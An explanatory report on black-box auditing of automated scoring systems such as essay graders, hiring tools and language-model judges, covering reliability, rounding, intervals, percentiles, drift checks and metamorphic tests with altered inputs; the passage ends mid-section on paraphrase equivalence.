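# Black-box auditing of automated scoring systems with altered inputs

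## Scored systems and what an outsider can test

A black-box audit of an automated scoring system is a test by someone who can submit inputs and see their scores but cannot look inside the system. The auditor submits an input, changes it in a controlled way, submits it again and compares the two scores. For example, one teamwork test describes two friends, Kendra and Alex, who lead a group project and clash over deadlines, and asks how they could have planned better. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) includes two answers that give the same advice. One advises them to sketch a schedule and then call a brief meeting of the group to revise it. The other uses plainer words: "First they can make a simple plan with dates." Walsh and Ivan's own grader gave both answers 4.6 out of 5. If an automated grader instead gave the first 4.6 and the second 3.8, the plainer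 wording would apparently have lowered the score by 0.8 points on a test that has nothing to do with wording.

Their grader is an example of a scored system, an automated system that takes an input such as an essay or résumé and returns a number or grade. Texas has used one since December 2023 to grade open-ended answers on STAAR, the state's school exams, while people review a quarter of the scores. The state's education agency estimates that grading by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). Hiring software works in a similar way. Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, offers one feature that compares a résumé with a job posting and another that measures how well an application matches the job, according to a summary of its court filings in Bot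 Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A credit score condenses a borrower's history of debts and repayments into a number that lenders use to judge the risk of default. Developers of AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare models, now widely use one language model to score the output of another, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026).

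The people these systems score often know little about it. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) point out in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* that employers typically do not tell applicants that software has screened them. Workday is currently arguing in court that there is no evidence its AI scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined an age-discrimination claim against it.

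### What the auditor can see

Black-box access is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, with no view of the model, code or training data. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur define it formally as a setting where the auditor of a system *f* chooses inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and observes only *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ). A query is one input together with its output. In a later version of the work, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare the auditor to someone allowed to crash-test a car, whereas an auditor with the model's weights (the numbers set during training) could also inspect every component.

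There are several levels of access between black-box testing and full inspection. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for access to some internal information, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights and its internal activity while it processes an input, and lets the auditor train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Whether black-box access is enough for a rigorous audit is in dispute, but outsiders rarely get to choose their level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the most advanced AI systems, reports that third parties are often limited to queries, and that even this access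 is at the developer's discretion.

An auditor who submits an essay can see how the finished system scores it, which is an advantage over reading documents and data. The auditor can't learn this from the training data alone, because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on choices made later in development.

Records of past decisions rarely show which property of an input affected its score. Suppose a school district gives an auditor 10,000 old essays with their automated scores, and the long ones scored higher. The grader may reward length, or better writers may have written more. The auditor cannot tell which from the records unless some of the essays differ only in length, and real essays almost never do. With black-box access, the auditor can make such a pair. The rescoring process in Texas has a similar limit. Schools filed 64,489 requests to rescore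 reading answers in spring 2026, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, 58% of which the computer had originally assigned. Because a human grader rescores each answer unaltered, the process can correct a score but cannot show which property of the answer caused the engine's error.

### Who does the auditing

Rhea and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. In an internal audit, the auditors work for the company being audited. In a cooperative audit, insiders and outsiders work together. In an external audit, the auditors are fully independent and do not work with the company. Other writers use these terms differently. Cen and Alur use "external" for an independent auditor whom the company hires, and "third-party" for one whom it does not. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* uses "internal" for audits that Rhea and colleagues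 would class as cooperative, and "adversarial" for those done without the developer's help. Because usage varies, it helps to check who paid for an audit that a company's press release calls "external."

An auditor's access tends to depend on their relationship to the system's owner. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists internal teams as having white-box access, trusted third-party auditors as having grey-box access, and outside researchers and civil society groups as having black-box access. All of them can test a system by altering its inputs. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the teamwork test, so theirs is an internal audit, although most of their experiments required only submitting text and reading the score. Internal auditors lack independence because their company benefits when its product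 does well.

### Construct, reliability and validity

An auditor has to know what quality a score is meant to measure, such as writing ability. This quality is called the construct. For educational tests, *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of related knowledge, skills and other abilities. A surface feature is a property of the input, such as length, file format or rare words, that is irrelevant to the construct. When surface features make scores differ, testing specialists call the effect construct-irrelevant variance. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, a professional body for educational measurement, describes this variance as distorting the meaning of the scores.

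Whether a feature is superficial depends on what the test is meant to measure. Spelling is part of what a language test measures, so a language grader that ignored it would be faulty. The test that Walsh and Ivan studied covers teamwork, communication and problem-solving, so spelling and grammar are irrelevant, and a grader that deducts points for errors in them is measuring the wrong thing. Length is harder to classify. Madnani and colleagues accept that it reflects verbal fluency, a legitimate part of writing proficiency, but they say that a longer essay should not automatically score higher and that a model relying mainly on length will not be fair. An auditor therefore needs the vendor to state what the test is meant to measure before calling any change in the score a fault.

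Two further terms come from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it or when irrelevant conditions change. Validity is the extent to which a score measures its construct. Reliability is necessary for validity. If a grader gives the same essay a 2 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday, at least one of those scores is wrong. When reliability is measured as the share of the variation in scores that is not random noise, the correlation between the score and the construct cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. For example, a reliability of 0.50 limits that correlation to about 0.71.

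It is not sufficient, though. Imagine a grader that counts the words in an essay and divides by 100. A 400-word essay gets a 4 today, tomorrow and next year, and so do 400 words copied from a cookbook. A small model shows what has gone wrong. Write the score as

*S* = *aC* + *bF* + *E*

where *C* is the construct, *F* a surface feature, *E* random noise, and *a* and *b* the weights of the first two. Submitting the same text twice holds both *C* and *F* fixed, so the two scores can differ only through *E*. If *E* is small the system looks highly reliable, even when *b* is large and *a* is zero. The auditor has to change *F* while leaving *C* alone, and then the score moves by *b* times the change in *F* (plus whatever noise there is).

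Rhea and colleagues use the psychometric word "facet" for a condition that varies between measurements while the others stay constant. Time and file format are examples. An audit with altered inputs is a reliability test in which the auditor picks a surface feature as the facet. Rhea and colleagues cite a textbook rule that a reliability of 0.80 is good enough for comparing groups, while decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. A system that falls well short of the relevant threshold on an irrelevant facet has a validity problem, but one that passes may still be insensitive to the construct or respond to some other surface feature that the auditor didn't vary.

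*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models that rate how appropriately second-language learners phrase a request, works through simulated data with a built-in preference for longer responses. Checks on the ratings' consistency and their agreement with human raters found no problem, although length accounted for part of the apparent reliability. Only a direct comparison of length with the gap between model and human ratings revealed the preference. Each additional standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, raised the model's rating relative to the human rating by 0.23 scale points.

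### How a surface feature gets into a score

An automated grader can reward long essays even if nobody decided that it should. Developers often build a grader by collecting answers that people have already scored and fitting a model to predict those scores. Texas did this with thousands of responses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Triple Over Computer Grading* (2026), and Walsh and Ivan did it with 26,571 responses from 910 students. The fitting procedure gives weight to any feature that improves the prediction, whether the feature causes good marks or only occurs alongside them. Proficient writers tend to write more and have larger vocabularies, so length predicts the human score, and rare words can too.

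Human scores correlate strongly with essay length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word counts on ASAP 2.0, a collection of human-scored student essays. Scores from the word-counting grader above would therefore have the same correlation with human scores on those essays. A model that used length alone would raise its predicted score by 0.71 standard deviations for every extra standard deviation of words, whether those words were padding or argument. A better model has other features and should rely on length less, but fitting it for accuracy will still tend to give length some weight if length carries information about human scores that the other features miss.

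Scores from graders that did not learn from human scores are less strongly correlated with length. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) examines language models that score essays without any training on graded examples. Human scores in the study have a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the models' scores have a median correlation of 0.42. This is consistent with the idea that graders come to favor longer essays partly by imitating human grades, although these models differ from fitted graders in many other ways. The 0.42 correlation also doesn't show that the models reward length itself. If good writers write more, even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with length. To measure the effect of length itself, someone has to lengthen an essay without improving it and submit both versions.

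### Comparing answers and comparing groups

Many audits of scored systems instead test whether one demographic group gets lower scores than another. New York City's Local Law 144 requires such an audit every year for automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor must report selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with impact ratios, which are each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor normally uses historical data, and may use test inputs only when there are too few records for a statistically significant result.

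The two kinds of audit can give opposite results. A hiring tool that assigned every applicant a random number would pass a comparison of groups, because all groups would have the same average, apart from chance. It would fail a test that submitted the same résumé twice, because the two scores would differ. A grader that responded only to the construct could still produce a gap between groups because, as Madnani and colleagues note, society distributes educational resources unequally and some differences in performance are to be expected.

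Each method also depends on a judgement that cannot be derived from the data. A comparison of groups needs a definition of fairness, and the definition chosen can determine the result. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. An audit with altered inputs can avoid that dispute, but it needs agreement on what is irrelevant to the quality being scored.

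The methods overlap when the altered feature signals membership of a group. In a 2004 study that Cen and Alur treat as a forerunner of black-box auditing, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. Human recruiters judged these résumés, but an auditor can apply the same design directly to software.

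### The four steps of an audit

The auditor first establishes what the system returns (a decimal, a letter grade, or a percentile) and how much the score varies when the input stays the same. If the teamwork grader varies by half a point on identical text, a drop of 0.8 after one rewording is weak evidence that the rewording lowered the score. The same drop would be stronger evidence if the grader always gave identical text the same score.

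Next the auditor designs two kinds of edits. A meaning-preserving edit leaves everything relevant to the construct unchanged, as the plainer answer about Kendra and Alex was supposed to do, so a valid score should not change. A meaning-changing edit should move the score in a known direction. For example, deleting the advice to consult the group should lower a score for collaboration. An audit needs both kinds because a grader that gave every answer a 3 would pass any test that used only meaning-preserving edits.

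The third step is to compare the scores. For a meaning-preserving edit, the auditor measures the divergence, which is the difference between the scores of two inputs that are equal in the construct. The auditor then has to work out how much of the divergence exceeds the system's ordinary noise, and whether the edit changed only the intended feature. Rewriting an answer in simpler words usually changes its length too, and may drop a shade of meaning that a careful human grader would have credited.

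Finally, the auditor decides how many queries to send, preferably before seeing many results. Queries cost money, and some systems limit them. Walsh and Ivan could have altered all 26,571 of their responses, but each alteration required more paid calls to a language model. They simulated samples of different sizes, concluded that they needed at least 500 responses to measure an average effect with the precision they wanted, and used 545.

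## What scores, intervals and percentiles reveal

Some scoring systems return only a point score, which is a single number or grade, such as 4.6 out of 5. Others add an interval, such as 70 ± 6, or give a percentile, which is the percentage of a reference group with lower scores. The same edit to an input can have a large effect on one form of output and no visible effect on another, so an auditor has to work out how the output relates to the underlying calculation.

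### Rounded scores

Suppose the grader of the teamwork test calculated its scores to one decimal place but reported only whole points. A drop from 4.6 to 3.8 after a rewording would appear as a drop from 5 to 4. A drop from 4.4 to 3.6 is just as large, but the auditor would see no change because both scores round to 4.

A single pair is therefore poor evidence about a small effect, but the average over many pairs can reveal it. Suppose an edit raises the underlying score by 0.2. An essay graded 3 will move up to a 4 only if its underlying score was already between 3.3 and 3.5, the top fifth of the range that rounds to 3. If the essays' underlying scores are spread evenly across such ranges, about one pair in five will change grade, each by a full point. The average change in grade is then about 0.2 points, the same as the change in the underlying score. With 500 different essays, about 100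 should gain a point and 400 should keep their grade.

Under suitable conditions, the mean of rounded values is approximately the true mean, and rounding to steps of width *h* adds about *h*²/12 to the variance. Sheppard published a more general version of this result in 1897, which Chen restates in *Non-asymptotic moment bounds for random variables rounded to non-uniformly spaced sets* (2020). The width of the steps mostly affects how many pairs the auditor needs. For example, the essay section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, is scored from 0 to 6 in half-point steps, according to ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE Scores* (2024). An edit worth 0.2 points would change about two in five of those scores by half a point each, so the average change would still be 0.2 points.

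*Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) describes an even spread of rounding errors as the naive expectation, but errors are not always spread evenly. If most of the essays had underlying scores close to 3.0, adding 0.2 would move hardly any of them past 3.5. Essays that already have the top grade can't gain a point, so a sample of excellent essays would understate the effect of any edit that raises scores. Choosing essays of widely varying quality, but none at the ends of the scale, helps with both problems.

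Resubmitting the same pair many times can't replace testing different pairs. Electronic Design's *Dither* gives the example of a measuring chip with a steady output of 47, where averaging more readings still gives 47. Engineers solve this by adding a small varying signal, called dither, which pushes the input back and forth across the rounding boundary. In an audit, differences between essays have the same effect. Random variation inside the grader can also have this effect, in which case repeating a single pair does help.

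### Grades from language models

A language model used as a grader assigns a probability to every possible grade before it outputs one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats the visible grade as a coarse version of a continuous distribution inside the model. A system that always reports the most probable grade discards the rest of that distribution. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that quite different distributions can produce the same grade.

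A model might give an essay a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3, then change those figures to 55% and 45% after an edit. A system that reports the most probable grade returns a 4 both times, even though the expected grade (the average weighted by probability) has fallen from 3.9 to 3.55. If the system picks a grade at random according to the probabilities, the auditor can estimate the shift by submitting each version 100 times and counting the 4s.

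Yes-or-no verdicts lose even more information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes such a verdict as a one-bit degradation of the probability behind it, which leaves many items tied. Some providers offer grey-box access to the probabilities, which lets an auditor calculate a continuous, unrounded score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that anyone publishing results from such graders state the score range, the rule for extracting a score, and whether expected scores came from probabilities or from the grades themselves. An auditor should ask a vendor for the same details, but the vendor may refuse, and may have chosen coarse grades to make the score harder to game.

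### Jumps and uneven scales

Rounding produces steps of a known size. Some systems also have jumps in the underlying calculation, where a tiny edit changes the score a lot. This could happen if a model first sorted applicants into types and then calculated scores separately for each type. One sign of a jump is a gap in the scores. For example, many inputs might score between 20 and 30 and many between 55 and 65, but none between 40 and 50. Rhea and colleagues found such a gap in the scores from Crystal, a tool that predicts job applicants' personalities.

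The average change is misleading when a system's scores move in jumps. If an edit raises the score of one input in ten by 30 points and leaves the others alone, the average change is 3 points, the same as if every input had gained 3. The median change is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the auditor should look at the individual changes as well as their mean. The auditor can also make the edit in stages, such as lengthening an essay by ten words at a time, to see whether the score climbs gradually or stays flat and then jumps.

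Averaging also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, recounts the psychologist Stanley Stevens's distinction between ordinal scales, where the numbers give only an order, and interval scales, where equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the quality being measured. Stevens allowed means only for interval scales. Letter grades are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise, and the gap between a C and a B need not match the gap between a B and an A. Moses also cites Lord and Novick's pragmatic reply, which was to treat ordinal measurements as interval ones and judge the resulting scale by its usefulness. The mean shift is a useful summary for an audit. To check whether the conclusion depends on equal spacing, the auditor can also count how many grades went up and how many went down, which requires only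 their order.

Comparing scores on different scales, such as grades out of 5 and out of 10, is riskier even when both are converted to percentages, because the scale itself can affect a language model's judgement. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers that a model used for grading and converted the results to a common scale. Moving the range up or down the number line lowered scores by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard and 5.6 on IFEval, two standard tests of AI models' responses. Scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a five-point scale for 19.9% of items in tasks that call for judgement and 11.8% in tasks with checkable answers. If a provider changes its scale during an audit, the auditor should therefore rerun the earlier pairs.

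### What an interval describes

Testing organisations usually calculate intervals from the standard error of measurement, or SEM. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, derives it by writing a person's score as *X* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the true score and *E* is random error unrelated to it. The variance of *X* is then the variance of *T* plus the variance of *E*. Reliability is the share that comes from *T*, so the error has a variance of SD² × (1 − reliability), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Its square root is the standard error:

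SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 10 × √0.09 = 3 points. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% interval is the score ± 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9 points. An applicant who scores 70 gets an interval from 64.1 to 75.9.

The auditor can also check a vendor's claims by using the formula to calculate reliability from a reported interval. A 95% interval of ±9.8 on the same scale implies an SEM of 5 and a reliability of only 0.75. The auditor needs to know the confidence level, and Harvill notes that 68% intervals are the most common in practice. An interval of ±3 implies a reliability of 0.91 at 68% confidence and about 0.98 at 95%.

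The "true score" in this calculation is the average a person would get over many repetitions of the test. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that someone must decide what changes between repetitions, such as the questions, the raters or the day, and that no choice is correct for every purpose. The interval usually expresses uncertainty about the person, who might have guessed better or been less tired on another day, rather than random variation in the scorer.

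According to ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*, two ratings of the same GRE essay agree about 97% of the time, but the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 0.40 points on the six-point scale. ETS calculated the SEM from people who took the test more than once. Given how closely the ratings agree, most of that error must come from the same person writing a better or worse essay on another occasion.

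Suppose the applicant with a score of 70 gets 74 after an edit that only adds rare words. The new interval runs from 68.1 to 79.9 and overlaps heavily with the old one, which can make the change look like noise. But overlap is a common test for comparing two people. Harvill explains that the standard error of the difference between two people's scores is √2 times the SEM, which is 4.2 points here. Two applicants' scores would therefore have to differ by more than about 8.3 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level, and a 4-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

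The SEM is the wrong measure for comparing an applicant's essay with an edited version of it, because whatever luck went into the original is also in the edited version. If the edit adds *d* points, the two scores are *T* + *E* and *T* + *E* + *d*, and their difference is *d*. If the system always returns the same score for the same text, the 4-point change is a real effect of the edit on that essay, however wide the intervals are. If the system is noisy, the auditor should compare the 4 points with the spread of scores from repeated identical queries.

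The interval also leaves out systematic error, which is the kind an audit is meant to find. Harvill counts systematic influences, such as skill at taking tests, as part of the true score because they recur each time the test is repeated. If a scoring system consistently rewards rare words, that bias therefore doesn't widen the interval, and a badly biased score can have a narrow interval.

### Working out which interval it is

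Vendors of automated scoring may mean different things by an interval. It might be the range of scores the system would give if it scored the same input repeatedly, or the range in which a human grader's mark would probably fall. It might also show how far apart several models' scores were before the system combined them.

Repeated identical queries rule out some of these meanings. If 50 submissions of one essay all return 70 ± 6, the interval does not describe random variation in the scores users receive. If the scores vary and about 95% of them fall between 64 and 76, it probably does. However, a provider may store its first answer and return it again, which makes a random scorer look consistent. The auditor can check for this by repeating the query from a different account.

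Scoring the same essay repeatedly can't show which of the remaining meanings a 95% interval has, because a consistent scorer could report an interval with any of them. To test whether the interval predicts human marks, the auditor can have people grade the same essays, and about 95% of their marks should fall inside it. Testing whether it describes chance variation in a writer's performance from essay to essay requires several essays by each writer.

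The width of the interval is another clue. Measurement error usually varies along a scale. For the GRE's Verbal section, ETS reports standard errors of 4.3 points at a score of 130, 2.5 at 160 and 1.7 at 170. A system that looks up the width in such a table gives inputs with the same score the same width. If two essays both score 70 but have intervals of ±4 and ±9, the system must be using something besides the score to calculate the width.

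An interval can be correct without being centred on the score. High scores tend to include some good luck, so Harvill's more precise formula centres the interval on an estimate of the true score that is closer to the group's average. With a group average of 50 and a reliability of 0.91, the interval for a score of 70 is centred at 50 + 0.91 × 20 = 68.2. Such an interval can move when the provider updates the group, even if the score stays at 70.

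### Percentiles and their reference groups

A score's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. In ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2018), a Quantitative score of 160 is at the 74th percentile of people who took the test between July 2014 and June 2017. In the 2025 edition, which covers July 2021 to June 2024, the same score is at the 50th. ETS says that a given score represents approximately the same ability whenever someone earned it, so the fall of 24 percentile points reflects a stronger group of test takers. According to its *Score Interpretation Resources*, ETS also publishes a separate table for people who plan to take an MBA, so the same score can have two percentiles at once.

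An auditor who submitted the original essays before an annual update of the reference group and the edited ones after it could mistake a percentile change caused by the new group for an effect of the edit. The professional standards for testing, which *Norms and Standardized Scores* quotes, require test publishers to describe their reference groups clearly and give the dates of testing. Vendors of hiring software may not provide such a description. If a tool ranks each applicant against the others for the same job, the auditor's test résumés could become part of the reference group and change the percentiles.

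Percentile points also differ in size. On a normal curve, people crowd together near the middle, so a small gain in score overtakes many of them, while at the top the same gain overtakes few. The auditor should therefore convert each percentile to the score scale before comparing or averaging changes. The conversion is

score = mean + SD × *z*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to the percentile. The 50th percentile has a *z* of 0 and the 60th a *z* of 0.253, so on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 the move between them is worth about 2.5 points. The 95th and 98th percentiles have *z* values of 1.645 and 2.054, and the move between them is worth about 4.1 points. The second edit looks less than a third as powerful in percentiles but has the larger effect on the score. If the auditor doesn't know the standard deviation, the differences in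 *z*, 0.25 and 0.41, still show which effect is larger.

A conversion table from the provider, if there is one, is better than this formula, because real scores are often not normally distributed. For example, many people reach the top of the GRE's Quantitative scale. In the 2025 table, going from 169 to the maximum of 170 raises the percentile from 86 to 91. The formula, with the actual standard deviation of 9.9, would convert that rise into 2.6 points instead of 1.

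Rounding affects percentiles too, most severely at the extremes. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, one percentile near the middle spans about a quarter of a point, but the step from the 98th to the 99th spans 2.7 points. GRE Verbal scores of 168, 169 and 170 all have a percentile of 99, so an edit that raised a score from 168 to 170 would not change the percentile. An auditor who sees only percentiles learns more from inputs that score near the middle.

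### Checking for drift

A rounded score does not show how close the result was to the next grade, an interval does not show systematic bias, and a percentile does not show what its reference group consists of. None of them shows whether the provider changed the system between two queries. Such changes are common in language models offered over the internet. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Two providers declined to give details of suspected changes, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

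An auditor can check for drift by resubmitting the same inputs over time. Rhea and colleagues resubmitted identical résumés to two hiring tools, first immediately and then a month later. The immediate repeat is necessary because it measures ordinary noise. Even then, one of the tools, Humantic AI, did not reproduce its scores perfectly. Rhea and colleagues had scored PDF résumés with the other tool, Crystal, four months before the plain-text versions. They argued that the delay did not matter to the comparison because Crystal had reproduced its scores exactly over a month. That is reasonable support, but Crystal could have been updated during the other three months.

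If the system always gives identical text the same score, a single changed score among the fixed inputs shows that something has changed. If the system is noisy, the auditor has to compare distributions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous measurements, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For categories such as grades, it uses the Population Stability Index, which adds up (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) over the categories, where *p* and *q* are a category's shares before and after. Suppose an essay gets a 4 in 90 of 100 runs in March and 70 of 100 in April, and a 3 in the rest. The index is about 0.27, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

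Rounding can hide drift just as it hides the effect of an edit. If every underlying score rises by 0.1 and the system reports whole grades, there is about a 12% chance that none of 20 fixed essays will change grade. Inputs close to a boundary are more sensitive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies this idea to language models by searching for "border inputs", where a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the distribution of its outputs. Tracking those inputs detected changes at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best black-box method. With an essay grader, the auditor can take an essay that scores 4, delete one sentence at a time until the grade falls to 3, and keep the versions on either side of the drop. The version graded 4 will change grade if the underlying scores fall slightly, and the version graded 3 will change if they rise slightly.

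If the auditor submits all the original essays in March and all the edited ones in April, an update between the two that raises every score by 0.3 will look like an effect of the edit. Submitting the two versions of each essay one after the other prevents most of this. The auditor should also submit the fixed inputs at the start, between batches and at the end to detect updates. If their percentiles change but their scores do not, the provider has probably updated the reference group, and the auditor can keep using the scores. If their scores change, the auditor can safely subtract the average drift only if the update moved all inputs by about the same amount. Otherwise, the auditor should rerun any pair with one version scored before the update and the other after it.

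## Designing the altered inputs

When a grader gives an essay 3.8, an outsider usually can't tell whether the essay deserved it. Software testers call this the oracle problem, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes as the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. The auditor avoids this problem by comparing two scores instead of judging one. If two answers give the same advice equally well, their teamwork scores should match, whatever the right score is.

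*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced this method for ordinary programs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network the answer is hard to check, but if every road runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. A program that returns two different distances has a fault, even if the tester never learns the true distance.

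A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) divides it into an input part, which specifies how to make the second input from the first, and an output part, which specifies how the two results should compare. For a teamwork test, the input part might be "reword the answer without changing its advice" and the output part "the scores match". A mismatch counts against the grader only if the auditor satisfied the input part, and most of the work of designing an audit goes into satisfying it. A match proves less, because a grader that scored every answer a point too low would still give equivalent answers the same score.

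### Three relations

Here *x* is the original text, *x*′ is the edited text and *f* is the grader. An edit that preserves meaning, such as adding blank lines to an answer about teamwork, should leave the score the same, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*). An edit that changes the meaning should lower or raise the score. Deleting the answer's advice to consult the group should lower it, *f*(*x*′) < *f*(*x*), and adding such advice to an answer that lacked it should raise it, *f*(*x*′) > *f*(*x*).

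A grader that breaks the first relation is oversensitive, because its score changes when only irrelevant features have changed. A grader is overstable if its score stays the same when either of the other relations requires it to change.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied these relations to language-processing software, often using a weaker version of the last two. One test added "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and required only that a sentiment score, which rates how positive a text is, not rise by more than 0.1. This makes sense if the tweet may already be as negative as the scale allows, but a system that ignores the added sentence also passes. An auditor should therefore use "should fall" where the damage is clear and "should not rise" where a reasonable person might dispute it.

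### Families of edit

Layout changes are the easiest edits to defend. Dev and colleagues add or remove blank lines between paragraphs, insert clusters of spaces within lines and indent the starts of lines. Every word stays in place, so the score should stay the same. On a writing test, though, paragraph breaks help show how the writer organised the argument, so the auditor should leave those alone. Saving a résumé as a PDF instead of plain text shouldn't change the score either, but the conversion can scramble columns or drop a heading. The auditor should extract the text from both files and compare them, because a résumé that lost a job title in the conversion may deserve its lower score.

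A paraphrase should also leave the score unchanged, unless the test measures wording. The crudest way to paraphrase is to replace words with dictionary synonyms, and it often fails. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) show this method turning "a happy man" into "a grinning man" and "a simple life" into "a bare life". They count such swaps as damage to the essay.

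To vary the reading level, Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite each answer in simpler or more complex English. They measured the result with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A plainer version should get the same score as the original on the teamwork test, though it might deserve a lower one on a writing test. But the originals averaged 54 words and the simplest versions 42, so a lower score on the teamwork test could be due to missing content.

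Spelling errors should not change the score on such a test either, as long as people can still read the text. Walsh and Ivan corrupted each character with a fixed probability, from 5% to 50%, by substituting, deleting or inserting letters. About 77% of five-letter words survive intact at 5%, but 17% do at 30% and 3% at 50%. Somewhere in that range, the auditor should start to expect a lower score, because a grader can't credit advice that nobody can read. Random letters are also unlike human mistakes, and Walsh and Ivan call their procedure a worst case. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters, which looks more like a real typo. With either method, the auditor should check for accidental changes to another real word, such as "now" in place of "not".

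Padding, such as a second copy of the answer or a sentence that restates the question, adds length without adding content. How it should affect the score is open to argument. Walsh and Ivan treat a restated scenario as meaningless text, while Kabra and colleagues think repeated sentences clutter an essay and should lose marks. Both views imply that padding should not raise the score, so that is the safer relation to test. The usual mistake is to add useful content. Dev and colleagues, for example, make longer versions that keep the same facts but include "additional explanation", which many scoring guides reward. Kabra and colleagues tested their additions both with the essay allowed to grow and with its length held constant, which helps to separate the effect of length from that of the added text.

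A stock phrase is a sentence that a candidate can memorise and put into any answer. Walsh and Ivan added a promise to approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental manner. Ideally this would earn almost no credit, but they concede that such phrases may be somewhat relevant, since respect is part of teamwork. An auditor can ask human graders how much credit the phrase deserves and then test whether the system gives more.

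Removing or reversing content should lower the score. To reverse an answer, Dev and colleagues rewrite it so that it clearly violates the scoring guide while keeping its topic and overall structure. Deletion is less certain, because the lost sentence may have been redundant or even harmful. People don't always agree that damage is damage. In a survey of 200 people by Kabra and colleagues, 68.6% gave a lower score after someone had shuffled an essay's sentences, but 14.5% gave a higher one. (The paper also says that every rater marked the altered essays down, which its own table contradicts.)

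An answer to a different question should score lower too. Walsh and Ivan created these mismatches by pairing real answers with the wrong questions, which left the length, spelling and style unchanged. The score might legitimately stay the same if the answer is generic enough to suit both questions, and it can't fall if it is already at the minimum. The researchers therefore tried an easier version for the grader, in which the new question tested a different skill, and a harder one, in which it tested the same skill. In the harder version, a misplaced answer about collaboration still described collaborative behaviour.

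Finally, the auditor can change one personal attribute, such as the name on a résumé, and expect the same score. A name may suggest race, sex, age and social class at once, and the rest of the text has to fit it. Changing David to Maria looks odd if the résumé still lists a fraternity. Whether a name is irrelevant depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues expected a sentiment score to stay the same when a name was swapped. They also tested software that decides whether two questions are duplicates, where changing the name in only one question should change the result.

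### Showing that a paraphrase is equivalent

If a paraphrase scores 0.4 points lower than the original, the vendor can reply that the paraphrase was worse. The auditor needs evidence that it wasn't, and automatic checks provide only some of that evidence.

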